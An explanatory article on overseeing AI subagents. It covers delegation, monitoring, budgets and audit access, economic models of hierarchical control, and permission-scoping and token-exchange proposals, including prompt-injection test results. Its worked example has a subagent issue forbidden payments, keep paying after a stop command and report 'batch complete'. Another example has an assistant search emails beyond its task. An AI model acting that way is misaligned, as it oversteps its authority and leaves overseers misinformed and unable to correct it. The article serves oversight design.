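# Oversight of Subagents Created by AI Systems: Monitoring, Budgets and Reporting Lines

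## What subagents are and what overseeing them requires

A subagent is an AI agent that another AI agent starts in order to do part of its task. For instance, a coding assistant asked to fix a bug in a large program might start three more agents, one to search the code, one to run the tests and one to read the documentation. The person who asked for the fix may never learn that four agents worked on it. Oversight of subagents is how that person, or the organisation they work for, limits what the subagents may do, monitors their work, stops it and reviews it afterwards.

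The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the work is done and whose instructions set its limits. The orchestrator is the agent that receives the task, divides it and starts the other agents. It is also called the "parent" or "lead agent" in technical documents. A hand-off passes a task or a result from one agent to another, and the hand-offs between the principal and the agent that finally acts form a delegation chain. A run is everything the orchestrator and its subagents do for one task. Subagents can start subagents of their own, so a run has a depth (the number of levels below the orchestrator) and a branching (how many subagents each agent starts). With a branching of four, a depth of one gives four subagents and a depth of two gives twenty in total.

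Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) spoke with insurers, online marketplaces and financial firms for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They found that few organisations yet connect agents to one another on purpose. Software development is the exception, since commercial coding agents already start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel.

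### The parts of an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. By itself, it cannot open a file or pay a bill. It becomes an agent when other software lets it use tools repeatedly. The blog post *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) gives this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Reid and colleagues break the loop into planning a step, acting, and observing the result.

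The harness is the software around the model. To take an action, the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, such as "search the payment queue for this week". The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the model's next input. A limit set in the harness therefore holds whatever the model writes, provided the agent cannot edit the harness or its settings, while a limit in the model's instructions depends on the model following it.

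Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers usually charge by the token. The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Instructions, conversation and every tool result must fit within this limit. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where an agent can run commands without reaching files or networks outside it.

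A trace is the record of what an agent was told, what it wrote and which tools it used. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The model writes some of this itself, while the harness records which tools ran and what they returned. An auditor has reason to trust the harness's record more than the model's own writing.

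### One delegation, step by step

A delegation is itself a tool call. In the toolkit that Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* documents, the orchestrator calls a tool named Agent and supplies a prompt, that is, a written task description. The harness then starts a second instance of a model with a fresh context window. That window holds the task description, the subagent's own standing instructions, the definitions of its tools and, normally, an instruction file belonging to the project. It does not hold the orchestrator's conversation with the principal, or the results of the orchestrator's earlier tool calls. (A variant called a fork copies the whole conversation instead.)

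An ordinary subagent learns what the principal said in conversation only if the orchestrator includes it in the task description. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that at first gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers concluded that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task.

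The subagent then runs its own loop, perhaps for dozens of tool calls, and ends with a final message. Only that message returns to the orchestrator. ClickHouse's *Subagents*, the documentation of a database company's agent builder, describes the same design, in which the parent never sees the intermediate steps. The orchestrator reads the message, decides whether it needs more work, and writes an answer for the principal. It may condense the subagent's report again in that answer, so even at a depth of one the principal can be reading a summary of a summary.

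Anthropic compared the resulting loss of information to a "game of telephone" and suggested that subagents save their output to shared storage and return only a reference to it. This preserves the output, but a saved spreadsheet, for example, does not show which tools the subagent used to make it.

The intermediate steps can still be kept, however. The Anthropic toolkit labels messages from inside a subagent with an identifier for the call that started it, so a developer's program can follow them even though the orchestrator does not. Much of the design of oversight concerns what the harness could show to somebody else that the orchestrator does not see.

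In June 2025, Anthropic's lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime. The current toolkit runs subagents in the background by default, so the orchestrator can do other work while they act and waits only when its next action needs a subagent's report.

### Why systems delegate, and what it costs

There are two main reasons to use subagents. Several can work at once, so independent parts of a task take only as long as the slowest part. Each subagent also fills its own context window with search results and half-finished reasoning, which leaves the orchestrator's window free for the plan. Anthropic's research system, now dated, shows both benefits. The lead agent typically started three to five subagents in parallel, each of which also made several tool calls at a time, and these changes cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex queries.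 On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The gain is weaker evidence for the value of teamwork than it may seem, because Anthropic attributes it mainly to the number of tokens used. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web, token use explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance. A single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. The 90.2 per cent figure therefore does not show whether a single agent with the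 same token allowance would have done as well.

Some early versions also wasted resources by starting 50 subagents for a simple query or searching endlessly for sources that did not exist. The engineers then wrote rules of thumb into the prompts: one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. At the time, they thought most coding work was a poor fit for multi-agent systems because its parts depend too closely on one another. That judgement now looks out of date, given what Reid and colleagues report about coding agents in 2026.

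*Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's account of one company's system, reports that for most problems an alternative to subagents "felt more natural", though subagents later proved very useful for handing a single narrow decision to a model in the middle of ordinary code. Its author also doubts that confining risky operations to subagents with less access improves security much. Anthropic's documentation, however, lists such restrictions among the benefits of subagents, and gives the example of a reviewer that can read documents but has no tool for changing them. Both views can be right, because the restriction stops that reviewer from altering a file by accident but does little if an orchestrator with wider access acts on whatever the reviewer reports.

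### A batch of vendor payments

A finance manager asks an agent to check the week's pending vendor payments and prepare a batch for her approval, adding that nothing may go out before she approves it. The request comes from *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test tasks for multi-agent systems. The manager and the team below are invented for illustration.

The orchestrator reads the payment queue, finds 31 bills and starts four subagents. One retrieves the purchase orders, which show what the company ordered. Another retrieves the receiving records, which show what arrived. A third checks for unusual amounts and vendors. When these three have reported, the fourth drafts the batch of payments.

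The manager's instructions set an authorization boundary, meaning what a principal has withheld. The system needs her approval to issue payments, email confirmations to vendors, mark the bills as in process, or post to the general ledger (the company's main book of accounts). The boundary also covers information, since only the internal finance team may see the queue and the purchase orders. The system already has the tools for the withheld actions alongside its drafting tools, because it will need them once she approves. Under a rule engineers call attenuation, an agent may pass on less authority than it has, but never more. The orchestrator may therefore give the purchase-order subagent read-only permission, but it may not give the drafting subagent permission to pay, because the manager has not yet given anyone that permission.

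She has four ways to keep the run within these limits. One is monitoring, in which a person or program watches the run as it happens. Here, a program could raise an alarm as soon as any subagent calls the payment tool.

A budget is a ceiling on what a run or an agent may consume. The company might allow four subagents, thirty minutes, a fixed number of tokens and no payments before approval. A ceiling on a whole run applies to all its agents combined. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. A ceiling is easy to enforce because it requires no judgement about what the agents are doing, but for the same reason it misses many problems. For example, a run can stay within all of these ceilings and still email the purchase orders to an outsider.

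Reporting lines specify who informs whom. By default, the four subagents report to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator reports to the manager. The company could add a second line so that the anomaly subagent also sends suspicious bills directly to the manager.

Audit access is the ability of someone outside the delegation chain to read the original traces. With it, an internal auditor can open the drafting subagent's trace a month later and see each tool call. Without it, she can audit only the orchestrator's account of the run. She also needs the company to have kept the traces and told the agents apart. To make agents distinguishable, Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identity for every running instance, even when several are copies of the same agent.

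### Three conditions of real oversight

Having the instruments for oversight does not guarantee that they work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively only if she has the power to change what happens, knows enough about the situation and the remedies, controls her own actions, and has intentions that suit the role. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the signs of trouble must be accessible, observable and timely, and that the overseer needs the authority to intervene and an intervention feasible at that moment.

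Self-control and intentions are qualities of the overseer, while the other requirements concern the arrangement around her. Delegation makes one of those harder to meet because the overseen agents also write the reports. Real oversight of a delegation chain therefore has three conditions: the principal learns of a deviation from a source that the overseen agents do not shape, learns of it in time, and can stop or reverse it. Nominal oversight has the outward form, such as a log, an approval step or a supervisor, but fails at least one of these conditions.

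Suppose the drafting subagent finishes a batch of 31 payments and, because it has access to a payment tool, issues two of them. Its final message reads "batch complete". The orchestrator tells the manager that 31 payments are ready for approval, and she approves them. Despite having a supervisor and an approval step, the company has not informed her that two payments were already issued. This can happen without any agent lying, because the subagent and the orchestrator each leave out details when they summarize. Anthropic illustrates the same gap between report and outcome with an agent that announces a flight booking, where the real outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the manager, the equivalent is the payment system's record. If the orchestrator checks that record for her, it may catch mistakes, but she still relies on an agent she is supposed to oversee to tell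 her what it found.

A trace includes the harness's list of tool calls, which would show the two payments, and the subagent's written reasoning, which might not. Reid and colleagues note that what a model writes about its plans can differ from the strategy it acts on, though they still consider such reasoning one of the best available aids to understanding an agent's decisions.

Human managers can rely on their subordinates' reports partly because an employee who hides a payment risks dismissal or a lawsuit. Reid and colleagues point out that these deterrents do not apply to agents, whose identities are transient. Independent records therefore have to provide some of the assurance that a manager gets from an employee's stake in the job.

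The second condition can fail even when the source is good. If the payment system's record goes to the accounts department, which compares it with the approved list every morning, the department may find the discrepancy twelve hours after the money has left. What counts as "in time" depends on how long the action remains reversible. The company can send the alert sooner, or it can hold every payment for a day so that the morning comparison is early enough. A hold on payments doesn't protect confidential purchase orders, though, because their disclosure can't be undone once an outsider has read them.

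Finally, the manager may learn of the first payment within seconds and still be unable to prevent more. When she presses stop, the orchestrator shuts down but the drafting subagent keeps paying. Reid and colleagues list this among the known failures of systems with subagents and recommend that shutting down an orchestrator also stop everything it has started. Sterz and colleagues class a malfunctioning stop button as a "pseudo-option", one that only seems to give its user influence. The manager would be no better off with a screen that let her approve payments but not halt one already under way. She would be responsible for payments she couldn't stop, which Gaube and colleagues describe as an illusion of human control.

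The same arrangement can provide adequate oversight of one kind of action but not another. An immediate alert from the payment system, a one-day hold and a working stop control give the manager real oversight of payments. But if the same subagents can also send email that nobody checks, her oversight of confidential information is nominal at best.

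## What the economics of organisations says about delegation in layers

Companies and governments passed work down through layers of people long before they did so with software, and since the 1960s economists have built mathematical models of what the person at the top loses by it. The models contain a principal and an "agent", which in economics means anyone who acts for somebody else. ("Subordinate" is the clearer word where software agents are also about.)

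The finance manager who approved 31 payments, two of which had already gone out, could have had the same experience with human staff. Her instruction may have weakened as it passed down the layers, or she may have approved a batch she could not judge. The orchestrator may have known that the two payments had gone out and not told her. The problem may also have been in what the orchestrator asked the drafting subagent to do, which she never saw. Economists have modelled each of these problems separately, and the remedies differ.

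### Losses that multiply

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, attributed a limit on the growth of firms to a loss of control at each level. Suppose the people at each level carry out a fraction f of what the level above them intended. After L levels, the fraction of the original intention that survives is fᴸ. With f = 0.9 and three levels, this is 0.9³ = 0.729, so more than a quarter of what the principal wanted is lost even though each level carried out 90% of what the level above intended.

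The calculation assumes that f is the same at every level and that no lower level recovers what a higher one dropped. People sometimes do recover it, for instance by reading the original memo. Similarly, if the orchestrator fails to pass on the manager's ban on payments, a subagent may still find it in the project's instruction file.

A "fraction of an intention" is also an odd way to measure a ban, because agents either respect a ban or don't. It is more natural to treat f as the probability that a single hand-off keeps the ban intact. The figure of 0.729 then assumes that f is 0.9 and that the three hand-offs fail independently. Depending on how much their failures overlap, the ban could survive in anywhere from 70 per cent of cases (no overlap) to 90 per cent (complete overlap). The value of f matters more. With independent failures, the ban survives three hand-offs in 97 per cent of cases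 if f is 0.99, and in 34 per cent if f is 0.7. The model gives no basis for choosing between these values.

Adding levels to a hierarchy can increase its output even if each level loses fidelity. If each agent delegates to four others, the four agents at depth one work at a fidelity of 0.9 and do as much wanted work as 3.6 perfectly faithful agents. The sixteen at depth two work at a fidelity of 0.81 but do as much wanted work as about thirteen perfectly faithful agents. In a firm, wages eventually make the next layer unprofitable. A principal who judges a run by how much it gets done could easily miss the loss of fidelity behind the higher output.

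Whether the loss limits a firm's size depends on how supervisors check on employees. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, showed that the height of the hierarchy does not limit size if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them, but may limit it if they can. An employee who knows the hour of the inspection can slack for the rest of the day. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, a survey of the field, notes that explaining the limits of firms this way proved less straightforward than Williamson had imagined. So f is better understood as something the principal partly chooses through the way she inspects.

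She may also be able to change the structure. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses simulated hierarchies of three to eleven levels to compare remedies such as a dual hierarchy, closer ties between each superior and subordinate, and mentoring. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) are more pessimistic in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. They let the quality of communication between levels change over time, and conjecture from their simulation that every hierarchy eventually becomes permanently uncontrollable. A simulation can make such a conjecture plausible without proving it. The decay also takes time, and an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context window and ends when its task does. Any gradual decay would have to build up in something that outlasts the run, such as an instruction file or shared storage.

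### Approving what one cannot judge

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a subordinate investigates several projects that initially seem identical and recommends one. With probability e he learns what every project is worth, and otherwise he learns nothing. The principal investigates too, and learns the same with probability E. Each can raise their own probability of learning by putting in more effort.

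Her favourite project is worth B to her, and his favourite is worth b to him. The two need not coincide, because he may care about perks or his career. On average his favourite is worth αB to her, and hers is worth βb to him. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means complete agreement. If the principal keeps the right to decide, the payoffs are:

Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − her cost of effort

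Subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − his cost of effort

The principal knows the projects with probability E, in which case she picks her favourite. With probability 1 − E she does not know them, and she accepts the subordinate's favourite if he does. If neither knows the projects, they do nothing and both get zero.

Now suppose the principal knows the projects with probability 0.1 and the subordinate with probability 0.9. She decides from her own knowledge in 10 per cent of cases. In another 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent, she is uninformed and approves his proposal, so he has real authority even though she always has formal authority. In the remaining 9 per cent, neither knows the projects and none goes ahead. Before the cost of effort, her payoff is (0.1 + 0.81α)B, which is 0.91B if the two agree completely and 0.505B if α is 0.5.

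It is rational for her to approve proposals without being informed about them. At least one of the projects would harm her badly, so choosing one blindly is worse than accepting a proposal that on average does her some good. Urging her to take more care would therefore change little unless it also became easier for her to learn about the projects.

The same numbers make an approval record hard to interpret, because a manager who rarely rejects proposals may have excellent agents or may know too little about what they are proposing. In the simplest version of the model, each side gets nothing from the other's favourite project unless their favourites coincide. If they coincide half the time, then in 100 cases the subordinate makes 90 proposals, and 45 of them are not what the principal would have chosen. The principal can notice this only when she knows the projects herself, a tenth of the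 time, so she overrules 4.5 proposals, or 5 per cent of the 90. A perfectly informed principal whose subordinate agreed with her 95 per cent of the time would also overrule 5 per cent.

Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that uninformed approval depends on the payoffs they chose. Suppose that one of the plausible projects would lose the principal money, and that the subordinate can give her what they call hard information, which she can verify instantly and at no cost. She can then refuse to approve anything until she has evidence that rules out the harmful project. For the finance manager, this would mean rejecting any batch that arrives without the payment system's own list of issued payments. Demanding a statement from the orchestrator that nothing has gone out would gain her very little, because this is soft information, which she can't verify.

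The timing of a review also matters. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors and external thesis examiners, who usually have to accept a document if they wait for it to arrive before getting involved. An approval step at the end of a run puts the manager in the same position.

In this model, a subordinate who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so a higher E leads to a lower e. By lowering E, overload and urgency reduce her control but encourage his initiative. Aghion and Tirole limit this trade-off to decisions where nobody knows the right action beforehand. Where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, they say that more checking unambiguously improves conduct. Deciding how best to search 31 bills for anomalies calls for initiative, but "Issue no payment before approval" is a rule both sides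 understand in advance, like the ban on embezzlement. The worry about stifling subordinates is therefore a reason not to supervise every search, but it doesn't justify leaving the payment tool unwatched.

The principal could instead let the subordinate act first and reverse his decisions afterwards, at a cost. Suppose that reversal costs 50, and that a bad decision costs her 20 in minor matters and 200 in major ones. She will reverse only the bad decisions in major matters, because reversing the others would cost more than it saved. But if reversal costs more than the largest loss it could prevent, her right to reverse is worth nothing, and she has in effect delegated the decision completely. Disclosure of the purchase orders is such a case, because nothing can undo it.

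### Supervisors who can hide evidence

A subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model may also prefer to keep the principal ignorant. He gains when she becomes informed only if β is greater than e. At e = 0.9, he would help her investigate only if her favourite project gave him more than nine tenths of what his own would. One answer is to appoint somebody to watch him, an arrangement Tirole had already studied in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986).

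In the model, a supervisor stands between the principal and a worker. The worker knows how easy his job is, and if it is easy, he can meet his target with little effort and keep the benefit. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy. She can hide proof but cannot forge it. The worker and the supervisor can make a secret deal, and the model assumes that they keep to it.

If the worker gains 100 when the principal never sees the proof, he would pay the supervisor up to 100 to report that she found nothing. To prevent this, the principal must offer the supervisor at least 100 for producing the proof. If proof turns up in one case out of five, these rewards cost an average of 20 per case. The principal can recover some of this by lowering the supervisor's basic salary, but a supervisor who dislikes risk will want compensation for an income that depends on luck. The principal could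 also ask less effort of the worker in situations where he would gain from hiding the proof. This reduces his gain, and therefore the bribe he would be willing to pay, but it also reduces output.

All of this depends on the report "nothing found", which an honest supervisor and a bribed one would both send. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a version in which the worker pays the supervisor beforehand not to monitor, so there is never any evidence to hide. It shows that the principal can ignore this possibility when supervision is likely to yield information cheaply. With software, the principal can at least check whether the monitoring took place. If the anomaly subagent reports that all 31 bills look normal, the harness's list of tool calls shows whether it opened them, though not whether it judged them well.

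Collusion also affects the value of the second reporting line that the company might add, from the anomaly subagent straight to the manager. Mookherjee's survey explains that if a supervisor and the workers do not collude, the principal does best to deal with all of them directly, because she can then obtain everything the supervisor knows at no extra cost. Collusion weakens that advantage and, according to the survey, typically widens the range of circumstances in which delegation works as well as any other arrangement. Since a direct line is worth less when the supervisor and workers coordinate their reports, the manager should ask where the anomaly subagent gets its information before she counts its report as a second opinion.

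### Letting a subordinate hire others

Besides supervising subagents, an orchestrator chooses which ones to start and what to ask of them, much as a building contractor chooses subcontractors. In *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995) found that a principal who leaves such dealings to a subordinate can do as well as under the best central arrangement if she monitors the parties' contributions sufficiently and the contracts are made in a particular order. They also found that these conditions are generally necessary.

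The difficulty they solve has two parts. A contractor who can either do work himself or pass it on tends to keep too much, because his profit grows with his own share. Mark-ups also stack. Suppose a subcontractor's real cost is 100 and she charges 110. The contractor adds his own 10 per cent and bills 121, and the principal cannot tell how much of the 121 was cost. (The figures are only an illustration.)

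Mookherjee lists the conditions that remove both problems:

- The principal observes either how much the contractor produces himself or what he pays the subcontractor.
- She signs with the contractor before he communicates or contracts with the subcontractor.
- The contractor is indifferent to risk, and no limit on his liability protects him from losses.

Because the principal can see the split of the work or its price, she can subsidise subcontracting or tax the contractor's own production until his bias disappears. She can also charge him in advance for the profit he expects to make from knowing more than she does, because of the order of contracting and his ability to bear losses. Delegation costs nothing only in the sense that she pays no more than if she had dealt with the contractor and subcontractor directly. She still pays for what each privately knows about its own costs. Mookherjee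 reports that the result extends to many layers, provided the hierarchy matches the way production divides into departments and sub-departments.

The principal needs to observe only one quantity at the hand-off and can leave the rest to the contractor. She has to observe it herself, because if she relies on his invoices, her subsidy gives him a reason to inflate them, and the subcontractor may be willing to help. Mookherjee calls this vulnerability to collusion a shortcoming of the whole approach, and adds that the principal may be unable to stop the two from talking before the contractor signs.

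For the finance manager, the nearest equivalent is to see directly, through the harness, the task descriptions the orchestrator writes and the resources each subagent uses. The counterpart to the order of contracting is to fix the run's limits before the orchestrator starts any subagents. The condition on losses has no counterpart, because an orchestrator owns nothing and cannot pay for a mistake, so the theorem does not cover her company's own agents. It fits better when she buys the service from a large vendor whose agents subcontract work to another vendor's agents. Mookherjee, writing about ordinary procurement, likewise considers the theorem most relevant to contractors that can absorb large losses.

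### Inspection as ceremony

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan doubted that managers in real organisations always want to know what is going on, as every principal in these models does. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) they argued that many organisations adopt offices and procedures because outsiders expect to see them, and that looking proper helps an organisation survive whether or not the procedures help the work. When a procedure conflicts with the work, the organisation keeps it on paper while staff get on with the job. Close inspection would expose the gap, so managers keep inspection ceremonial and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

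In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power made a related argument about the spread of auditing in Britain. Auditors increasingly checked whether an organisation had a system of controls, and looked less at the work the system was supposed to control. An organisation can pass this kind of audit without anyone learning whether its work is good.

From outside, a ceremonial approval looks the same as the uninformed approval in Aghion and Tirole's model. One way to tell them apart is to offer the approver reliable information that takes no effort to obtain. Aghion and Tirole's principal would use it at once, since only the effort of finding out kept her uninformed. An organisation that keeps its approval step to satisfy an insurer or a regulator would not need the information to make its decision, and may prefer not to have it on file. Better logs would help the uninformed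 principal but do little for the ceremonial one, who needs an outside auditor with no stake in a good result.

The sociological account can be pushed too far. Power himself described audits that change conduct, because staff reorganise their work around whatever the auditors count, though perhaps in a direction that nobody wanted. In the economic models, inspection improves conduct when both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, the people inspected can't predict the inspection, and they lose something if they are caught. A ban on early payments easily meets the first condition, and a company can arrange unpredictable checks of traces for very little money. Software agents differ from staff on the third condition, what they lose if they are caught.

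### Which assumptions fail for copies of one model

An orchestrator and its subagents are often copies of a single model, started with different instructions. They draw no wages, so the principal cannot pay any of them Tirole's reward for producing evidence or recover it from a salary. Developers do use a numerical score called a reward in training, which makes the behaviour that earned it more likely in future. This can shape a model's general habits, but a finance manager who uses the model cannot offer it a bonus during a run. Calvo and Wellisz's result weakens for the same reason. An unannounced check can still detect problems, but it deters only someone who minds the consequences.

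The results depend less on self-interest than they first appear to. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate's preferred option differs from the principal's because he has private benefits. But the 81 per cent depends only on who knows what, and the approvals harm the principal only if α is below 1, which could happen because a task description left out half of what she wanted. Similarly, a careless summary can hide a problem as well as a bribe can, leaving her with the same ambiguous "nothing found". If agents aren't self-interested, however, she can no longer predict how they will respond when she changes the incentives. She also has much less reason to fear that close checking will stifle initiative, because that fear assumes a subordinate who weighs his effort against his private gain.

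The assumption of independent persons also fails, which can weaken checks but help instructions survive a chain of delegation. In Tirole's model the supervisor and the worker need a secret deal to mislead the principal together, whereas copies of one model may make the same mistake without any contact. Suppose a drafting subagent and a checking subagent each fail on one batch in ten. If their failures are independent, one batch in a hundred is wrong and gets past the checker. If they fail on the same batches, one in ten does. Now suppose an instruction passes through three hand-offs that each fail on one task in ten. The manager's ban survives in 73 per cent of cases if the failures are independent, and in 90 per cent if they occur on the same tasks. So a company that uses one model throughout may find that its instructions are passed on reliably but its internal checks are weak, and good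 results on instructions would be poor evidence about the checks.

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applies the economics of incentives to teams of AI agents. In the model, a designer employs n identical agents, sees only one noisy measure of their combined output, and pays each agent a fixed sum plus a share of that measure. The noise grows more than proportionally with the size of the team. Ray proves that when output becomes harder to measure, the designer should use a smaller team, which reduces the need to weaken the agents' rewards. In one family of cases, the best reward does not change. For example, if the variance of the noise rises with the square of the team's size, the best reward per unit of output stays at half the price of that unit, and a fourfold increase in the underlying variance halves the best team size. Ray then adds a self-interested supervisor who spends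 resources on measuring more precisely, and finds that adjusting the team's size still softens the effect of harder measurement on rewards.

Ray's result offers limited guidance on oversight. It depends on agents being risk-averse, which Ray defends by arguing that very low payoffs might exhaust an agent's budget and make it shut down. Without risk aversion, Ray's equations set no upper limit on the best team size. Ray's supervisor also decides only how precisely to measure and has no finding to conceal, so the problem Tirole studied cannot arise. Finally, the model assumes that larger teams are disproportionately harder to measure. Experimenters could test this by giving teams of different sizes the same work and comparing the designer's measurements with what the teams actually produced.

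The same goes for the other quantities. The 0.9 and 0.1 in the worked cases were chosen for easy arithmetic, and no theorem fixes f, E or α for a system of software agents. The theory does identify three things worth measuring: how often a restriction survives each hand-off, how often the principal could have judged a proposal without the orchestrator's account of it, and whether a report of "nothing found" comes with a record of the search. Only experiments can show how much is lost at each additional level, and a system with f close to 1 could run several levels deep before the loss became noticeable.

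## Formal proposals for limiting and tracing delegated authority

When agents pass on a restriction, such as a ban on early payments, through task descriptions, it can get lost at any hand-off. Security engineers therefore propose software outside the models that records what each agent may do, checks every tool call against that record and blocks any call the record does not allow.

This works only for limits that someone can write as a list. The authorization boundary that Xu and colleagues define includes reserved actions, the audiences for sensitive information, and a critical constraint in ordinary language. Software can check the first two, but a constraint such as "be fair to our oldest vendors" must still be passed on in words, so accuracy at each hand-off matters as much as before.

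### Permissions as sets

A permission can be treated as a set of allowed actions. If the orchestrator holds {read, write} and a subagent's job normally comes with {read, pay}, the subagent receives the intersection, which is {read}. Because an intersection contains only actions found in both sets, no subagent can obtain an action that an agent above it lacked, however many hand-offs follow.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, builds a full model on this idea. A principal chain is an ordered list p₀, p₁, …, pₙ, where p₀ is the human and each later member received its authority from the one before. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) lists the permitted resources R, action types A and data classifications D, together with X, the pairs of action types that may not occur in the same session. Two scopes combine like this:

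S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions intersect, while prohibitions accumulate. A scoped principal is a member of the chain with the scope

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

where S_role(pᵢ) is whatever the company generally allows an agent in that role. The infrastructure does this calculation, so an orchestrator that asks for more on a subagent's behalf doesn't get it.

Two hand-offs separate the finance manager from the drafting subagent in her run. The table applies the definition to her case, using invented roles. All the data has one classification and X is empty for now, so only resources and actions change.

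| | Resources | Action types |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's grant, S(p₀) | queue, purchase orders, receiving records, draft batch | read, write |
| Orchestrator's usual role | the same four, plus the ledger and the bank account | read, write, pay |
| Orchestrator's scope, S(p₁) | queue, purchase orders, receiving records, draft batch | read, write |
| Drafting subagent's usual role | queue, draft batch, bank account | read, write, pay |
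| Drafting subagent's scope, S(p₂) | queue, draft batch | read, write |

Both roles normally include permission to pay, but the manager did not grant it for this run. The first hand-off therefore removes that permission, and the drafting role can't restore it.

The drafting subagent's scope is still too wide. Muruaga's basic check tests separately whether the action type is in A and whether the resource is in R. Since the subagent is allowed to write, and the queue is one of its resources, it is allowed to mark bills as in process, which the manager had reserved for herself. To confine writing to the draft batch, the company would need the model's optional map from action types to resources.

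Approval also needs care, because a scope can't grow within a session. Xu and colleagues add that finishing the preparatory work does not authorise the next step, so completing a draft doesn't release the payments. To make them, the company can either open a second session or include payment in the scope from the start and require an approval token for each use. In Muruaga's design, such a token works once and contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the action, its target and its parameters. If a subagent changes an amount after the manager approves it, the fingerprint no longer matches and the payment fails.

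Muruaga proves from these definitions that reach never grows along a chain. The resources an agent can affect, given what is left of a six-part budget, are always a subset of what its parent could affect. An attacker who takes over the drafting subagent therefore gains only that subagent's reach. But the theorem allows reach to stay the same at every level, because the intersections change nothing if each role is as wide as the manager's grant.

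The proof also takes the initial grant as given. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives the example of an assistant with standing access to a calendar, email and internal messages. A user asks it only for free meeting slots and wants it to consult only the calendar. The assistant finds the slots and then starts searching related emails, which its permissions allow. Muruaga proposes that whoever starts the session declare the intended task beforehand, listing resources, actions and explicit exclusions, so that the system can refuse calls that are generally permitted but irrelevant to the task.

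### Forbidden combinations

Actions that are harmless separately can cause harm together. If the company lets agents in the run email vendors about missing invoices, one subagent can read the purchase orders and another can email their contents to an outsider. X is designed to prevent this. Once any agent in the session has read a purchase order, the gateway (the program between the agents and their tools) refuses external email from all of them. The rule applies even when different subagents do the reading and the emailing, but it can be evaded by doing them in separate sessions.

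Muruaga tested this on InjecAgent, a collection of test cases for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a tool's output to redirect the agent. None of the 544 data-theft attacks succeeded when the list of forbidden pairs was complete, but 39.9 per cent succeeded when one pair was missing. The protection therefore depends on whoever writes the list foreseeing every pair that should be forbidden.

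The rule would also stop legitimate questions to vendors. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the share of user tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fell by 8.6 percentage points with all of Muruaga's checks switched on and a simulated human granting approvals, and by 13.9 points without the approvals. These are synthetic tests, and Muruaga designed the more sophisticated attacks in the study himself.

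### Tokens that can only shrink

Programs usually show what they may do by presenting an access token, a piece of data unrelated to the tokens in which models read text. *CAPMAS* (2026), a proposal for multi-agent systems, illustrates the usual problem with a user whose token covers both project files and personnel records. If an agent that only handles projects receives this token with its task, it can open the personnel records too.

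OAuth, the most widely used framework for such tokens, supports this through token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020) standardised in *RFC 8693*. A program gives its token to an authorization server and asks for a different one. An orchestrator could exchange its own token for one that covers only the payment queue and pass that to a subagent. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, points out that only the server can narrow the token. Each hand-off therefore requires a round trip to the server, which also gives the server a chance to record or refuse it.

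Sources disagree about whether the new token shows where it came from. *AIP* says it carries no record of the original chain. Muruaga objects that the standard provides a field for the acting party, which can contain earlier actors nested inside it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft standard by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), says that the field exists but there are no common rules for preserving, extending and validating the chain from one exchange to the next, which could explain the disagreement. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds a similar inconsistency between types of token. A company can therefore keep the record today, but it can't assume that another company's server will.

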